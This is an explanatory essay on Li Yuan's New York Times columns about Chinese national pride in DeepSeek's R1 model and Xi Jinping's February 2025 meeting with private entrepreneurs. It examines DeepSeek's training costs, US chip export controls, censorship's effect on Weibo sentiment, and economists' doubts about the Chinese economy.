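# Li Yuan on Chinese pride in DeepSeek and the state's embrace of the company

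## Who is Li Yuan, and what was DeepSeek when she wrote about it?

Li Yuan is a Chinese-American journalist who writes The New New World, a New York Times column on technology, business and politics in China. (Her byline follows the English order, so Yuan is her surname.) In early 2025 she wrote two columns prompted by DeepSeek, an AI company in the eastern Chinese city of Hangzhou. "Inside China, DeepSeek Provides a National Mic Drop Moment" came out on 28 January. "Is Xi's Sudden Embrace of Business for Real? China Is Left Guessing." followed in February, days after Xi Jinping, China's leader, met a group of private entrepreneurs in Beijing.

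In both columns, Yuan could assume that Times readers freshly remembered the stock market drop set off by DeepSeek, and that many would also remember the American limits on chip sales to China and Beijing's years of cracking down on its own technology companies. Later readers need that history, and some sense of how Yuan works.

### Yuan's career and method

Yuan comes from Yinchuan, in northwestern China, and began her career at Xinhua, the state news agency, which posted her to Afghanistan, Thailand and Laos. She then spent 14 years at The Wall Street Journal, first covering telecoms in New York, later editing the paper's Chinese-language website in Beijing, and from 2015 writing a weekly column on Chinese technology. The New York Times hired her as its first Asia technology columnist, starting in May 2018. *NY Times hires WSJ's Yuan as Asia tech columnist* (Roush, 2018) reprinted the announcement.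 In it, her new editors praised her sources in the region's tech industry and listed some of her subjects, including apps that had caught on in the Chinese countryside, sexual harassment in tech firms, and Beijing's push to own stakes in internet companies.

Her column is reported analysis, in which she argues in her own voice and relies mostly on what people tell her and what they post online. "I monitor the buzzwords on the Chinese internet," she told Kurosawa (2024) in *Li Yuan on China's Crisis of Confidence*. Her examples were "run", meaning to emigrate, and "the last generation", used by young people who had decided against having children. She reads such expressions as signs of a public mood that people cannot voice directly, in a country where, she says, economists may not speak about how bad the economy is. Slang also gives her evidence where official information is missing. In the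 same interview, she said that the premier's yearly news conference and the online database of court verdicts had disappeared, as had the youth unemployment rate for some months in 2023, before it came back with a new definition.

Yuan described her routine to Jeremy Goldkorn in December 2022, in *After the protests, a glimmer of hope*. Elite politics in China is "a black box", she said, so she talks to as many people as she can and spends all her waking hours reading Weibo, a public microblogging site, and WeChat, the country's main messaging app. Many of the people she talks to will not give their names. Her February 2025 column quotes a mergers lawyer, the founder of a listed company and a businessperson with thousands of employees. Yuan writes that the businesspeople she interviewed asked for anonymity because they feared retaliation.

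The method is good for finding out which opinions are circulating and how people phrase them, but it cannot show how many people hold them. Censors have already screened the posts she reads, and readers cannot check an unnamed founder's record or motives. Yuan acknowledged such limits when she told Goldkorn, "It's not scientific," about one impression she had formed from talking to protesters.

Yuan's podcast probably affects who agrees to talk to her. In May 2022, during the long Covid lockdown of Shanghai, she and other Chinese journalists who worked for Western media founded Bu Mingbai ("I Don't Understand"), a Chinese-language podcast of uncensored interviews. The authorities blocked it from the second episode on, according to ChinaFile's *Bu Mingbai Podcast*, and its name became a sensitive word on the Chinese internet. Listeners still spread it inside China by dropping the recording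 into WeChat groups without comment, so that censors have nothing to catch, as the writer Ian Johnson explained at the event recorded in Asia Society's *China Reporting in Exile*. When protests against the Covid rules broke out in late 2022, Yuan posted a request for participants to interview and had more replies than she could handle. Few foreign correspondents can reach people in China that way. But those who answer the host of a banned podcast are likely to be more critical of the government than other people in China, so the views she attributes to "people" may not be representative.

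In March 2024, ten months before DeepSeek alarmed Americans, she told Kurosawa that Westerners are wrong to think the Chinese government is strategic. In her view, it is merely free to do whatever it wants. She expected the economy to keep slumping, and she thought the United States should not base policy on exaggerated fear of China. Nationalist bloggers regularly attack her, and one had just named her an "anti-China force" when she spoke to Goldkorn.

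### A trading firm's AI company

DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a hedge fund that Liang Wenfeng, an engineer born in 1985, founded in 2016 with two classmates from Zhejiang University. The fund used machine learning to choose its trades and built large computing facilities to do so. In July 2023 Liang founded DeepSeek, which High-Flyer owned and funded. According to *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock*, from the Stanford Cyber Policy Center, he hired new graduates and doctoral students from leading Chinese universities and let them largely choose their own tasks. The paper says the company looked as "Silicon Valley" as a company could.

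In December 2024, DeepSeek released V3, a large language model, which learns from enormous amounts of text and can power a chatbot. On 20 January 2025, it released R1, a reasoning model built on top of V3 that writes out its working, often for pages, before it answers. OpenAI, the American maker of ChatGPT, had introduced the first such model, o1, only four months earlier.

DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to teach the model to reason. The model attempted problems with known solutions, algorithms graded its answers, and the training reinforced what had led to correct ones. This takes fewer human raters than the usual way of refining a chatbot, which Leslie (2025), in *Chinese AI Model Shocks the World*, suggests is one source of DeepSeek's savings. The technical paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), reports that R1-Zero, an early version trained with this technique alone, reasoned well but produced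 text that was hard to read and mixed Chinese with English. DeepSeek therefore started again, first training the model on a few thousand examples of readable, conversational reasoning. It then repeated the reinforcement learning, trained the model on ordinary writing as well as reasoning, and finished with another round of reinforcement learning aimed at making it helpful and harmless.

DeepSeek then released R1 as an open-weight model, which means that anyone may download its weights for free and run or adapt it. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and they determine how it behaves. In its release note, DeepSeek (2025) announced a licence that allows commercial use and "distillation", which means training another model on R1's outputs. OpenAI kept o1's weights private and sold access to the model. DeepSeek also sold access to R1, but at a much lower price. VentureBeat's *Open-source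 DeepSeek-R1 uses pure reinforcement learning to match OpenAI o1* reported that OpenAI charged $60 for a million tokens (fragments of words) of output, while DeepSeek charged $2.19, about one twenty-seventh as much.

DeepSeek claimed that R1's performance was "on par" with o1, and its announcement showed R1 ahead on three benchmarks and just behind on two. Leslie points out that companies tend to pick tests that make them look good, and outside researchers later got more mixed results. In one medical comparison, o1 did better on the US doctors' licensing exam and at summarising scans, while the two were about equal at diagnosing patients from case descriptions. R1 was a real rival to o1, though not clearly better, and that was enough for investors given its price.

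On Monday 27 January 2025, a week after the release, shares in Nvidia, the American company that makes most of the chips behind modern AI, fell 17%. Nvidia lost $589 billion in market value, the most any company had lost in a single day. Constellation Energy, the biggest owner of American nuclear plants, lost a fifth of its value. Both valuations had rested on the assumption that better AI models would need ever more chips and electricity. People had believed reasoning models to be "impossible without significant amounts of resources", the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati told Leslie. Now a little-known firm that reported spending far less than its American rivals had built one, and its chatbot was the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store.

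Nvidia's shares recovered from the panic within a month. A reasoning model may be cheap to train and still need a lot of computing power each time it answers a question, so the case for buying chips remained. Yuan's first column appeared the day after the crash, when nobody knew the shares would recover.

### What Washington was withholding

DeepSeek's model caused a sell-off, as the same model from an American start-up might have. It also caused an argument between governments because DeepSeek was Chinese, and the United States had been trying for more than two years to keep the best AI hardware out of China.

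The rules date from 7 October 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) describes two sets of restrictions. The first requires sellers to get a licence before sending China certain high-performance chips, computers that contain them, or parts for a supercomputer. The second requires a licence to supply Chinese factories that produce chips beyond a set level of sophistication, and is meant to stop China from making the chips it can no longer buy. If a Chinese company owns the factory, officials start from a "presumption of denial". Americans also need a licence to give these factories any help. Some of the rules apply to goods made outside the United States.

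Washington justified all this on security grounds, arguing in the release that China uses such chips to build weapons, speed up military decisions and commit human rights abuses. Thea Rozman Kendler, an official quoted in the release, also cited China's ambition to lead the world in AI by 2030 and spoke of "U.S. technological leadership". Keeping chips from an army and staying ahead of a competitor are different goals, but people who argued over DeepSeek in 2025 often conflated them. R1's quality was weak evidence about whether the People's Liberation Army was short of chips, but it gave people much more reason to doubt that the controls would preserve a long American lead in AI.

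ChatGPT appeared a month after the American chip controls of 2022, and DigiChina's *Beyond DeepSeek* calls the two events "dual shocks" for China's AI developers. The government had launched a grand plan for AI five years before, and Chinese commentators asked why the breakthrough had happened elsewhere and how Chinese developers could now compete. According to the Stanford Cyber Policy Center, Liang responded by working on new model designs that suited a country with limited access to advanced chips. DeepSeek trained V3 on the H800, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to stay within the 2022 limits. People in China celebrated R1 in large part because DeepSeek had succeeded under American restrictions.

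### Why a friendly Xi was news

Xi's meeting with entrepreneurs three weeks later drew interest because the Chinese government had begun a campaign against the country's large private technology firms in late 2020. The first major deal it stopped was a share sale.

Ant Group ran Alipay, one of China's two dominant payment apps. Jack Ma controlled Ant, which was an affiliate of Alibaba, the e-commerce company he had co-founded. Ant planned to list its shares in Shanghai and Hong Kong on Thursday 5 November 2020 and raise about $35 billion, more than any company had ever raised in a share sale. In October Ma criticised China's financial regulation in a speech. On the Monday before the listing, regulators summoned him and Ant's two top executives. The next day the Shanghai exchange called off the listing.

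The Shanghai Stock Exchange's *Decision to Suspend the Listing of Ant Group* cites the meeting with regulators and "a change in the regulatory environment on financial technology", and concludes that Ant might no longer qualify to list. It does not mention Ma's speech. Regulators did have ordinary reasons to worry about Ant, which arranged consumer loans on a huge scale while carrying little of the risk itself. But those reasons were not new, and regulators acted about a week after Ma spoke and two days before trading was to begin. Few people in business thought the timing was a coincidence. Hackett (2020) wrote in *Why regulators sidelined Ant Financial's record-setting IPO* that the matter of "who calls the shots in China" was now settled for anyone who had doubted it.

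In 2021 officials then opened a data-privacy investigation into the ride-hailing company Didi, days after it listed in New York, and Didi eventually had to leave the exchange. Gordon (2026), in *China's decision to block the $2 billion Meta-Manus deal*, traces a "yearslong chill" in Chinese technology to these two cases. Yuan covered the crackdown as it happened. *Li Yuan*, the Japan Times' page of her reprinted work, lists a January 2022 column headlined "As Beijing takes control, Chinese tech companies lose jobs and hope", whose summary says the crackdown was killing the entrepreneurial drive that had made China a tech power.

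Gordon credits DeepSeek with helping to end the chill. But Xi had been in power throughout it, and the entrepreneurs he invited to Beijing in February 2025 had all seen what happened to Ant.

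## What did Li Yuan find in the Chinese celebration of DeepSeek?

Yuan found people delighted with DeepSeek and badly in need of good news. She opened her January column, *Inside China, DeepSeek Provides a National Mic Drop Moment*, by reporting that people in China were saying DeepSeek marked a "tipping point" in the technological rivalry with the United States and Silicon Valley was in its "darkest hour". On the evening of Monday 27 January, four of the ten most popular topics on Weibo were about DeepSeek. A hashtag about Liang's visit home drew more than 50 million views, and one user asked the nation to protect him.

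Other reporters saw the same mood. CNN's Simone McCarthy counted more than a dozen trending hashtags, including one about DeepSeek overturning American stocks overnight. Defense One (2025) described crowds of visitors in Liang's home village, where banners read that his hometown was proud of him.

Some of the pride was about where DeepSeek's engineers had studied. In July 2024, Liang told the Chinese outlet Waves that nobody on the team behind V2, an earlier model, had come back from overseas. Many people in China had come to believe that Americans invent things and Chinese companies find uses for them, and they welcomed a team trained entirely at home as evidence against that belief. Yuan drew on interviews in which Liang talked about confidence and innovation. In ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, an English translation of the Waves interview, Liang says that Chinese companies had enough capital to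 innovate but lacked confidence. When ChatGPT appeared, he says, Chinese investors and big technology firms thought the gap was too wide and settled for building applications.

Yuan also reported that Kai-Fu Lee, an AI investor who once ran Google's China business, felt vindicated. Yuan quoted Hu Xijin, the retired editor of the Communist Party tabloid Global Times, who wrote that a country with China's technological resources "cannot truly be suppressed", that sanctions in one area would only spur wider progress, and that American chip policy "may ultimately backfire on the U.S."

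Very little of this is Yuan's own opinion. She attributes the grand statements to social media, state news outlets or named people, and usually avoids endorsing them. She adds the context of a stagnating economy and a discouraged technology industry, for which she writes that people saw DeepSeek as "a shot in the arm". She does state in her own voice that DeepSeek can build models as good as OpenAI's at a fraction of the cost, though in the next paragraph she calls this a "claim". She says more about Hu's view of the export controls than about her own. That is reasonable in a column about a celebration, written within a day of the crash, but Hu's argument lasted longer than the celebration, and Yuan did not test it.

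### Two thousand chips and $5.6 million

The argument for a backfire starts with how few chips DeepSeek seemed to need. Yuan wrote that the company used about 2,000 Nvidia chips, compared with as many as 16,000 for its American rivals.

The smaller number comes from DeepSeek's technical paper on V3, the model on which it built R1. According to heise's *DeepSeek*, the paper describes a cluster of 2,048 H800 chips and assumes a rental price of $2 an hour for each. Training took 2.788 million chip-hours, which comes to $5.576 million at that price. If every chip ran without a break, training lasted about 57 days.

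Chip-hours are a better comparison than chip counts, since a company may use more chips to finish sooner. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares V3 with Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model that performed about as well or worse. Meta used 30.84 million hours on the H100, a better chip than DeepSeek's. DeepSeek needed about one eleventh of the chip time, a bigger reduction than in the column's numbers.

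Most of that saving comes from V3's design. V3 is a "mixture of experts", a model divided into many parts, only a few of which work on any given fragment of text. It has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion at a time, whereas Llama uses all 405 billion of its parameters. The ratio of parameters used is also about eleven to one. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applied standard formulas for training costs to V3's design and predicted 2.5 million chip-hours, close to what DeepSeek reported. So DeepSeek's figure is believable and consistent with what is known about AI training.

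However, $5.576 million is the cost of one successful training run. DeepSeek's paper states that the figure excludes earlier research and trial experiments on designs and data. It also leaves out the later work that turned V3 into R1. Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* attributes the confusion mostly to the public reaction, since DeepSeek had printed the caveat itself. According to heise, analysts at the chip research firm SemiAnalysis thought the sum was probably a small part of the total cost.

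The 2,000 chips were likewise a single cluster and only part of what the company could use. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis guessed that DeepSeek had more than 50,000 advanced Nvidia chips, which people in the Chinese industry thought absurd. On 26 January, two days before Yuan's column, a Chinese venture capital firm gathered dozens of AI researchers and investors for a private discussion, which Schneider, Zhang and colleagues (2025) translated in *DeepSeek*. The participants estimated that the company had 10,000 A100s, an older Nvidia chip, and perhaps 3,000 H800s. Even this lower estimate is more than six times the number in the column.

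### Did the export controls backfire?

Hu is right only if the controls caused the efficiency. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) notes that Washington followed the 2022 rules with further restrictions in 2023 and 2024. Nvidia could sell the H800 in China until the October 2023 restrictions. DeepSeek trained V3 on a type of chip that the United States had at first permitted, so its success reflects a gap in the 2022 rules more than any failure of the stricter ones that followed. A ban on new purchases hurts a laboratory slowly, as its existing chips age and its rivals buy better ones.

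The H800 did have a handicap, because chips that train a model together must constantly exchange results, and the H800 does this more slowly than the version Nvidia sold elsewhere. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) explains that DeepSeek made up for this by changing how it divided the work among its chips. The American rule clearly led to this Chinese engineering solution.

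The link to the controls is weaker for DeepSeek's other savings. Researchers at Google had built mixture-of-experts models years before the controls. Liang told Waves that DeepSeek's best-known invention, a way of cutting the memory a model needs while it runs, started with one young researcher's personal interest. DeepSeek also had a commercial reason to cut costs, because it sold access to its models at prices low enough to start a price war in China. Liang said it still made a small profit.

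Still, scarcity probably pushed the whole industry in this direction. The participants in the January discussion said that Chinese companies had to put low cost first because of "certain restrictions". *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) likens the controls to a selection pressure in evolution. It cites an estimate from the research organisation RAND that Chinese models cost between a sixth and a tenth as much to operate as comparable American ones. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a study of thirty semiconductor companies in which the firms affected by the controls spent more on research and filed more patents. The study is less impressive evidence than it sounds, because a company cut off from its suppliers has to spend more on research just to replace what it used to buy.

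Liang gave the best evidence against the backfire argument six months before the celebration. When Waves asked him about raising funds, he said money had "never been the problem" and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem." He never described the shortage of chips as a help. In the same interview, he estimated that Chinese laboratories needed about four times as much computing power as the world's best to get the same result, because their model designs and their use of data were each about half as efficient. He was trying to close those gaps, and DeepSeek had come a long way by the end of 2024.

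Researchers also need chips to find efficient methods. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) argues that they have to run experiments to learn which ideas work, so a limit on computing power may also slow the search for ways around it. DeepSeek could run its early experiments because High-Flyer had bought thousands of A100s before the controls existed. A Chinese start-up founded a few years later could not have done the same.

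Liang seems to have held to his view. In July 2026, a purported transcript of a long meeting between him and investors spread online. *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng says China trails US AI* (Li, 2026) reported his estimate that China was six to 18 months behind the United States, mainly because it lacked computing power, not talent. Bloomberg could not verify the transcript. But *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026) reported that DeepSeek suspended a funding round partly because Liang was frustrated by the online reports of what he had said, which suggests that the document drew on a real meeting.

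The extracts published in The Low Down's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's fundraising meeting* also contain the most persuasive version of Hu's argument. Liang says Chinese companies may have a lasting cost advantage. He says American companies have not developed the skill of keeping costs low "because they don't have to do it".

These positions are compatible, because a shortage can make engineers more efficient and still leave them behind. "Backfire" is the stronger claim that Chinese AI is now further ahead than it would have been with free access to Nvidia's best chips, and nobody has shown that. DeepSeek also publishes its methods, so an American company can use them on a far larger stock of chips. Participants in the January discussion concluded that DeepSeek might do even better with 100,000 or 200,000 chips, and that "no company has enough".

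Smuggling makes the question harder to settle. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 4 December 2026) estimates that enough restricted Nvidia chips to draw more than 1.5 gigawatts of power had ended up in China. According to the leaked minutes analysed in ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, Liang told investors that DeepSeek can "acquire some noncompliant chips". If he did say this, Chinese laboratories may owe some of what they have achieved under the controls to hardware that the controls were supposed to keep out.

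Washington tightened the restrictions again in late 2026. Experts quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China's AI Labs* (2026) expected less access to chips in the short term and a stronger incentive for Beijing to develop its own. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, wrote that Chinese models could end up as much as nine months behind their competitors. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, written in March 2025, had argued that controls could at best slow and disrupt China's efforts, and that even this depended on preventing large-scale smuggling and keeping Huawei from offering a workable substitute for Nvidia's chips.

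### "National destiny"

Yuan mentioned in passing that some people thought DeepSeek could change the country's destiny. The phrase came from Feng Ji, whose studio made the hit video game *Black Myth: Wukong*. He had called DeepSeek an achievement on the level of guoyun, or national destiny. In *DeepSeek and Destiny*, an essay for ChinaTalk, Afra traced how the word then spread. It comes from an old idea that a dynasty's fortunes follow the movements of the heavens, and until recently Afra had met it mainly in costume dramas. Xi had also used it, though not in an astrological sense, when he told scientists in 2018 that reform "concerns national destiny". In early 2025 it suddenly became common. People asked DeepSeek to tell their fortunes, and feng shui masters travelled to Liang's family home to study how the house was sited.

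Yuan thought people were joyful because DeepSeek gave them a brief respite from a weak economy. Afra's explanation goes deeper. Afra looked back to the pandemic, when relatives spent months in lockdown and many people wanted to leave the country. On this account, talk of destiny was "therapeutic" because it made those years part of a story that ends well. Afra also saw an older grievance behind the joy. For decades, foreigners had dismissed Chinese technology as copied or stolen, and engineers wanted to prove them wrong.

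The most widely shared statement on the subject was a fake reply to Feng, written in Liang's name, which spread across the Chinese internet on the eve of the Lunar New Year. It said that DeepSeek had only stood on the shoulders of giants and added a few screws, and that the nation's real destiny lay with stubborn people who build things. Many readers thought it was genuine. Afra thought it spread because people wanted their technologists to be that humble. The fake shows, as a list of trending topics cannot, that not all of the patriotism was boastful.

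### How much can Weibo show?

Yuan's numbers show that DeepSeek was getting a great deal of attention, but a view is not an endorsement, and one person can account for many views. Attention also attracts more attention. Nukta's *DeepSeek's global success received by Chinese with pride and glee* quotes Chen Jianuo, a magazine employee in Beijing, who felt proud of DeepSeek's popularity abroad after noticing that it was trending on Weibo.

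Censorship is the larger problem. Yaqiu Wang (2026), a human rights researcher, warns in *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate* against taking Chinese enthusiasm for AI at face value. Wang cites an international KPMG survey in which 69% of respondents in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 35% in the United States. But Chinese censors have removed articles whose writers called for access to foreign AI tools or asked whether China was becoming an "AI island" cut off from everyone else. When Lao Dongyan, a law professor in Beijing, criticised a planned national online ID system, the authorities deleted her posts and suspended her account. Most of the independent organisations that might have turned private worries into public pressure are gone. Wang adds that some complaints do get through, for instance about scams and lost jobs.

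Wang was writing about AI in general, and none of this makes the pride of January 2025 insincere. Tourists went to Liang's village without being told to. But censorship distorts the proportion of praise to doubt, because Weibo users could praise DeepSeek safely but took a risk if they wrote that China's AI companies would be better off without the Communist Party's supervision. One reader who lived in China commented under Afra's essay that they had seen very little new optimism around them, and wondered whether the mood had changed outside technology circles.

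Some doubts appeared in public, in forms the authorities could tolerate. Nukta's report quotes one institution's plea to "leave the narrow prism of triumphalism". The private industry discussion was more sober than anything on the trending list. Its participants said that followers need only about a tenth of the computing power that pioneers do, and they counted DeepSeek among the followers.

### Were DeepSeek's engineers competing with America?

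Hu and the Weibo users treated DeepSeek as part of a contest between countries, and so did many Americans. In March 2025 CJR, an American magazine about journalism, asked Viola Zhou about this view. Zhou, who covers Chinese technology for the news site Rest of World, objected to the assumption that everyone in Chinese business acts to compete with America. DeepSeek's researchers had become active on X after the release, and she watched them discuss technical problems with people at American companies. To her, they seemed proud of a scientific result and eager for their peers to notice it. Companies, she said, wanted a reputation and a way to survive fierce competition at home. She acknowledged that there might also be "some sense of nationalism."

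Zhou's objection does little to weaken Yuan's column as a record of the celebration, because the people celebrating did talk about beating America. But it is a reason not to attribute their motives to DeepSeek. In UTS's *What does the man behind DeepSeek want?*, the media scholar Wanning Sun found nothing in Liang's interviews to suggest that he wanted to be a poster child for nation-building. He hoped to change China by showing its engineers that they could do original work, which is a different ambition from defeating the United States. Yuan later devoted an October 2025 episode of her podcast (EP-174) to American anxiety about China.

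### The same argument in 2026

Chinese officials quickly adopted Hu's line. GZERO Media's *How DeepSeek changed China's AI ambitions* quotes the foreign minister, Wang Yi, as saying in March 2025, "Where there is blockade, there is breakthrough." Global Times had already made a similar argument in 2023, when Huawei released a phone with an advanced Chinese-made chip, declaring that Washington's "extreme crackdown" had failed.

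The paper returned to the theme on 20 October 2026. A day earlier, the US Department of Homeland Security had published an order, dated 24 July, that told federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products from their systems and barred them from buying or using other companies' products built on its technology. The department said sensitive data could reach China. Global Times' *Washington issues penalty tickets in vain while staring at DeepSeek's taillights* (2026) dismissed this as speculation and pointed out that a new DeepSeek model had just come top among open-source models in a web development ranking. It said the ban had "done nothing to slow the progress" of Chinese AI.

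That is true, but it proves little. A rule about which software American civil servants may use was unlikely to slow a laboratory in Hangzhou. Chip controls might, but the editorial doesn't distinguish between the two. It also repeats that DeepSeek trained an "R1-class model" for roughly $6 million, and compares this cost of one training run with the hundreds of millions of dollars invested in OpenAI's models, which covers a much wider range of spending.

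The tone also hardened. In January 2025 Hu wrote that American policy "may" backfire, and the people Yuan quoted were mostly surprised and happy. By October 2026 Global Times asserted that DeepSeek had narrowed the gap with the top American models and "soon outpaced them". But if the leaked transcript is genuine, DeepSeek's founder had told investors during the company's first funding round, which closed in June 2026, that China was at least six months behind.

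## Why did she doubt Xi's embrace of private business?

Yuan thought Xi had turned to entrepreneurs because he needed them, and she saw little in his record to suggest he would leave them alone. DeepSeek's founder had already met the premier by the time Xi gathered a group of entrepreneurs in Beijing on 17 February 2025.

### Liang's two meetings

DeepSeek released R1 around noon on 20 January, and Liang then went to a meeting in Zhongnanhai, the leadership compound in Beijing, where Premier Li Qiang sought comments on a draft of the government's annual work report. According to Geopolitechs' *DeepSeek founder becomes a guest*, nine people spoke, including a champion gymnast and a senior librarian, and Liang was the only guest from a company that makes large language models. ChinaTalk's *Deepseek Meets Li Qiang, Data Labeling Subsidies, Taiwan's Debt, Automation Optimism* (2025) noted that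 Robin Li of the search company Baidu had attended a similar meeting a year earlier. ChinaTalk took Liang's invitation as political recognition and called such attention "double-sided", since it can bring a company state money and contracts but also more scrutiny.

Officials must have invited Liang before anyone knew how the world would react to R1, so someone in government had probably noticed DeepSeek's earlier models. RFA's *China's DeepSeek has close ties to Beijing* (2025) suggested that government ties could explain the company's rapid progress, but a meeting on the day of R1's release cannot have helped DeepSeek build the model. In *Dario Amodei + DeepSeek's New Burdens*, an anonymous article for ChinaTalk, Code Smith called the evidence of state involvement "flimsy".

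Xi held his own meeting four weeks later. It was the first high-level symposium on the private economy since 2018, and Yicai's *China Holds First High-Level Symposium on Private Economy in Six Years* (2025) reported that technology entrepreneurs made up a larger share of the guests than last time. Xinhua's *Xi urges healthy, high-quality development of private sector* (2025) names the six executives who spoke:

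- Ren Zhengfei of Huawei, which makes phones, telecoms equipment and chips
- Wang Chuanfu of the carmaker BYD
- Liu Yonghao of the agricultural group New Hope
- Yu Renrong of the chip company Will Semiconductor
- Wang Xingxing of the robot maker Unitree
- Lei Jun of Xiaomi, which makes phones and electric cars

State media did not report what advice they gave, according to Wenxuecity (2025), a Chinese-language website.

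Liang attended but did not speak. Xinhua and the state broadcaster named only some of the guests. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, based its report of Liang's attendance on a Weibo post by Yuyuantantian, an account of the state-owned China Media Group. Jack Ma sat in the front row but away from the seats facing Xi. *Not just Alibaba's Jack Ma* (Gordon, 2025) reported that Chinese commentators drew up seating charts to work out which companies were in favour.

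In her full column, Yuan writes that Liang attended the symposium and reports an investor's fears about what official attention would do to DeepSeek. A shortened version in the Indian newspaper DT Next does not name Liang as a guest and presents DeepSeek mainly as a reason for the country's good mood.

### What Xi promised and what he asked for

Xinhua published a summary of Xi's speech the same evening. Six months later, the Communist Party journal Qiushi published a much fuller text, which Pekingnology translated in *Xi's speech to private entrepreneurs in Feb 2025 now available* (2025).

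Xi told the entrepreneurs that their difficulties were temporary and solvable, and did not come from the system itself. He promised to open more of the economy to private companies on the principle that "anything not forbidden is permitted", and to let capable ones lead major national research projects. He said governments and state-owned companies would pay private firms what they owed. He also promised to stop officials from imposing arbitrary fines and pursuing companies for profit.

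In return, Xi asked entrepreneurs to focus on their core business, strengthen "independent innovation", obey the law and step forward in a national crisis. He also asked them to love their country and "be grateful for the great era and for the Party's policies", a demand that Xinhua's English summary left out. He complained that some private companies had "diversified blindly" and warned that the state would protect only their lawful interests.

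Several of these promises would restrain local officials, but none would protect a company from a campaign that the central leadership had ordered. Xi said officials must carry out the Central Committee's decisions in full and without delay.

### Yuan's argument

Yuan's first reason is Xi's record. She sums up his economic thinking as "bigger role for the state, and smaller role for the market". Under him, she writes, China pulled back from the pro-business policies that had made it the world's second-largest economy, and its tech crackdown sent accomplished founders into early retirement or exile. State television showed many of the executives at the meeting, including Jack Ma, taking notes as Xi spoke. A venture capitalist told her that it "felt like a teacher lecturing students".

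She then attributes the new warmth to the struggling economy and to AI, which had begun to matter in China's rivalry with the United States. Private companies produce more than 60% of China's output and provide more than 80% of its urban jobs, according to the state broadcaster. A businessperson with thousands of employees told Yuan that the Party therefore had an interest in treating entrepreneurs better. This is a reason to expect Xi's friendliness to last at least as long as the slump. But the founder of a listed company told her that the Party allows no rival to its power and so would always be wary of private business.

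Yuan argues that state support could itself do damage, because Beijing might meddle more in companies "in the name of supporting them, suffocating innovation and competition". DeepSeek is her main example. In the weeks before the column, China's three big telecoms operators, the state utility and major oil companies had announced partnerships with it, and some provinces planned to use its models in government services. Jielin Dong, who researches China's tech industry, wrote on X that "all resources are flowing toward DeepSeek", leaving other Chinese AI developers short of funding and customers. The founder of an AI start-up agreed that DeepSeek would divert funding.

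DeepSeek might suffer as well. The venture capitalist told Yuan that Liang was now spending his time at political meetings and pleasing officials of every rank. Losing that time could seriously hurt a small company whose founder works closely with the researchers.

Yuan made no prediction but quoted a social media user who asked whether China was now like Shanghai in 1949 or Shenzhen in 1979. Communist forces took Shanghai, the country's commercial capital, in 1949. The Party at first assured many factory owners that it still needed them, but by the end of 1956 it had brought almost all private industry under state control. China began experimenting with markets and foreign investment in Shenzhen, on the border with Hong Kong, at the end of the 1970s, and it grew into a city of private companies. A businessperson who heard friendly words from the Party in either place could not have been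 sure what would follow. "No one knows," another user replied, adding that many of the senior leaders at the symposium probably didn't know either.

The column ends with a comic video that circulated on WeChat after the meeting. In it, a Ming dynasty official asks a businessman how to bring some life into the market, and the businessman answers, "Just leave it alone." The video has since disappeared, and Yuan does not say who deleted it.

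### Xu Chenggang on what DeepSeek could not fix

Yuan draws most of the column's economics from Xu Chenggang, an economist at Stanford. Xu told her that Xi called the meeting because an almost unknown start-up had made a much stronger impact than Xi's own top-down approach. Xi "wanted the private enterprises to help him find a way out of trouble", Xu said.

Xu thought DeepSeek's arrival and other good news could make investors more confident, and that the economy would benefit if the momentum lasted. He still expected the economy to keep declining, but he thought China might escape the serious crisis he believed had begun a year earlier. The decline would then be slower and steadier, giving the country "a chance to catch its breath".

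He did not think that DeepSeek, or AI in general, could fix the underlying problem of weak demand. Chinese people and companies were buying too little of what the economy could produce, which pushes prices down. (Xu had been among the first to point out signs of deflation.) AI lets businesses produce more with the same staff and equipment. If spending does not rise too, even more goods will go unsold.

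Whether AI worsens the imbalance depends on what companies do with the gains. If they raised wages or spent heavily on new data centres, AI would add to demand as well as supply. Xu said only that AI "could" make the imbalance worse, which is reasonable. His more general point, that a technological success does not by itself give households more to spend, does not depend on that claim.

A week after the symposium, Pettis (2025) reached much the same conclusion in *What Does Xi's Meeting With Entrepreneurs Mean for the Private Sector?* Michael Pettis teaches finance at Peking University and writes for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. He distinguishes two explanations of the slump. In the first, the pandemic and falling house prices frightened people into spending less. This hurt businesses, which then cut jobs and wages, frightening people further. If so, a strong gesture from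 Xi might help reverse the spiral.

The other explanation is that China relied for too long on high savings and increasingly unproductive investment, and that its households receive too small a share of national income to buy what the country makes. If so, low confidence is a sensible reaction to the problem, and a pep talk will help only briefly. Pettis thinks much of the trouble is structural in this way. He notes that consumption in Japan stayed weak long after its property market had bottomed out. In China, almost weekly announcements meant to support house prices and spending had achieved little.

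Pettis advised readers to watch whether the government would spend more of its budget on boosting demand. Giving households a larger share of income requires transfers from businesses or governments, so a real fix for weak demand could cost some of the companies Xi was courting money.

### How strong was her evidence?

All five businesspeople in the column are anonymous. Yuan describes Xu as critical of Xi's leadership, and nobody she quotes argues that Xi has changed his mind about private business. Wenxuecity, however, found that Weibo comments on the symposium were overwhelmingly supportive and that the main hashtag had passed 70 million views by about nine that evening.

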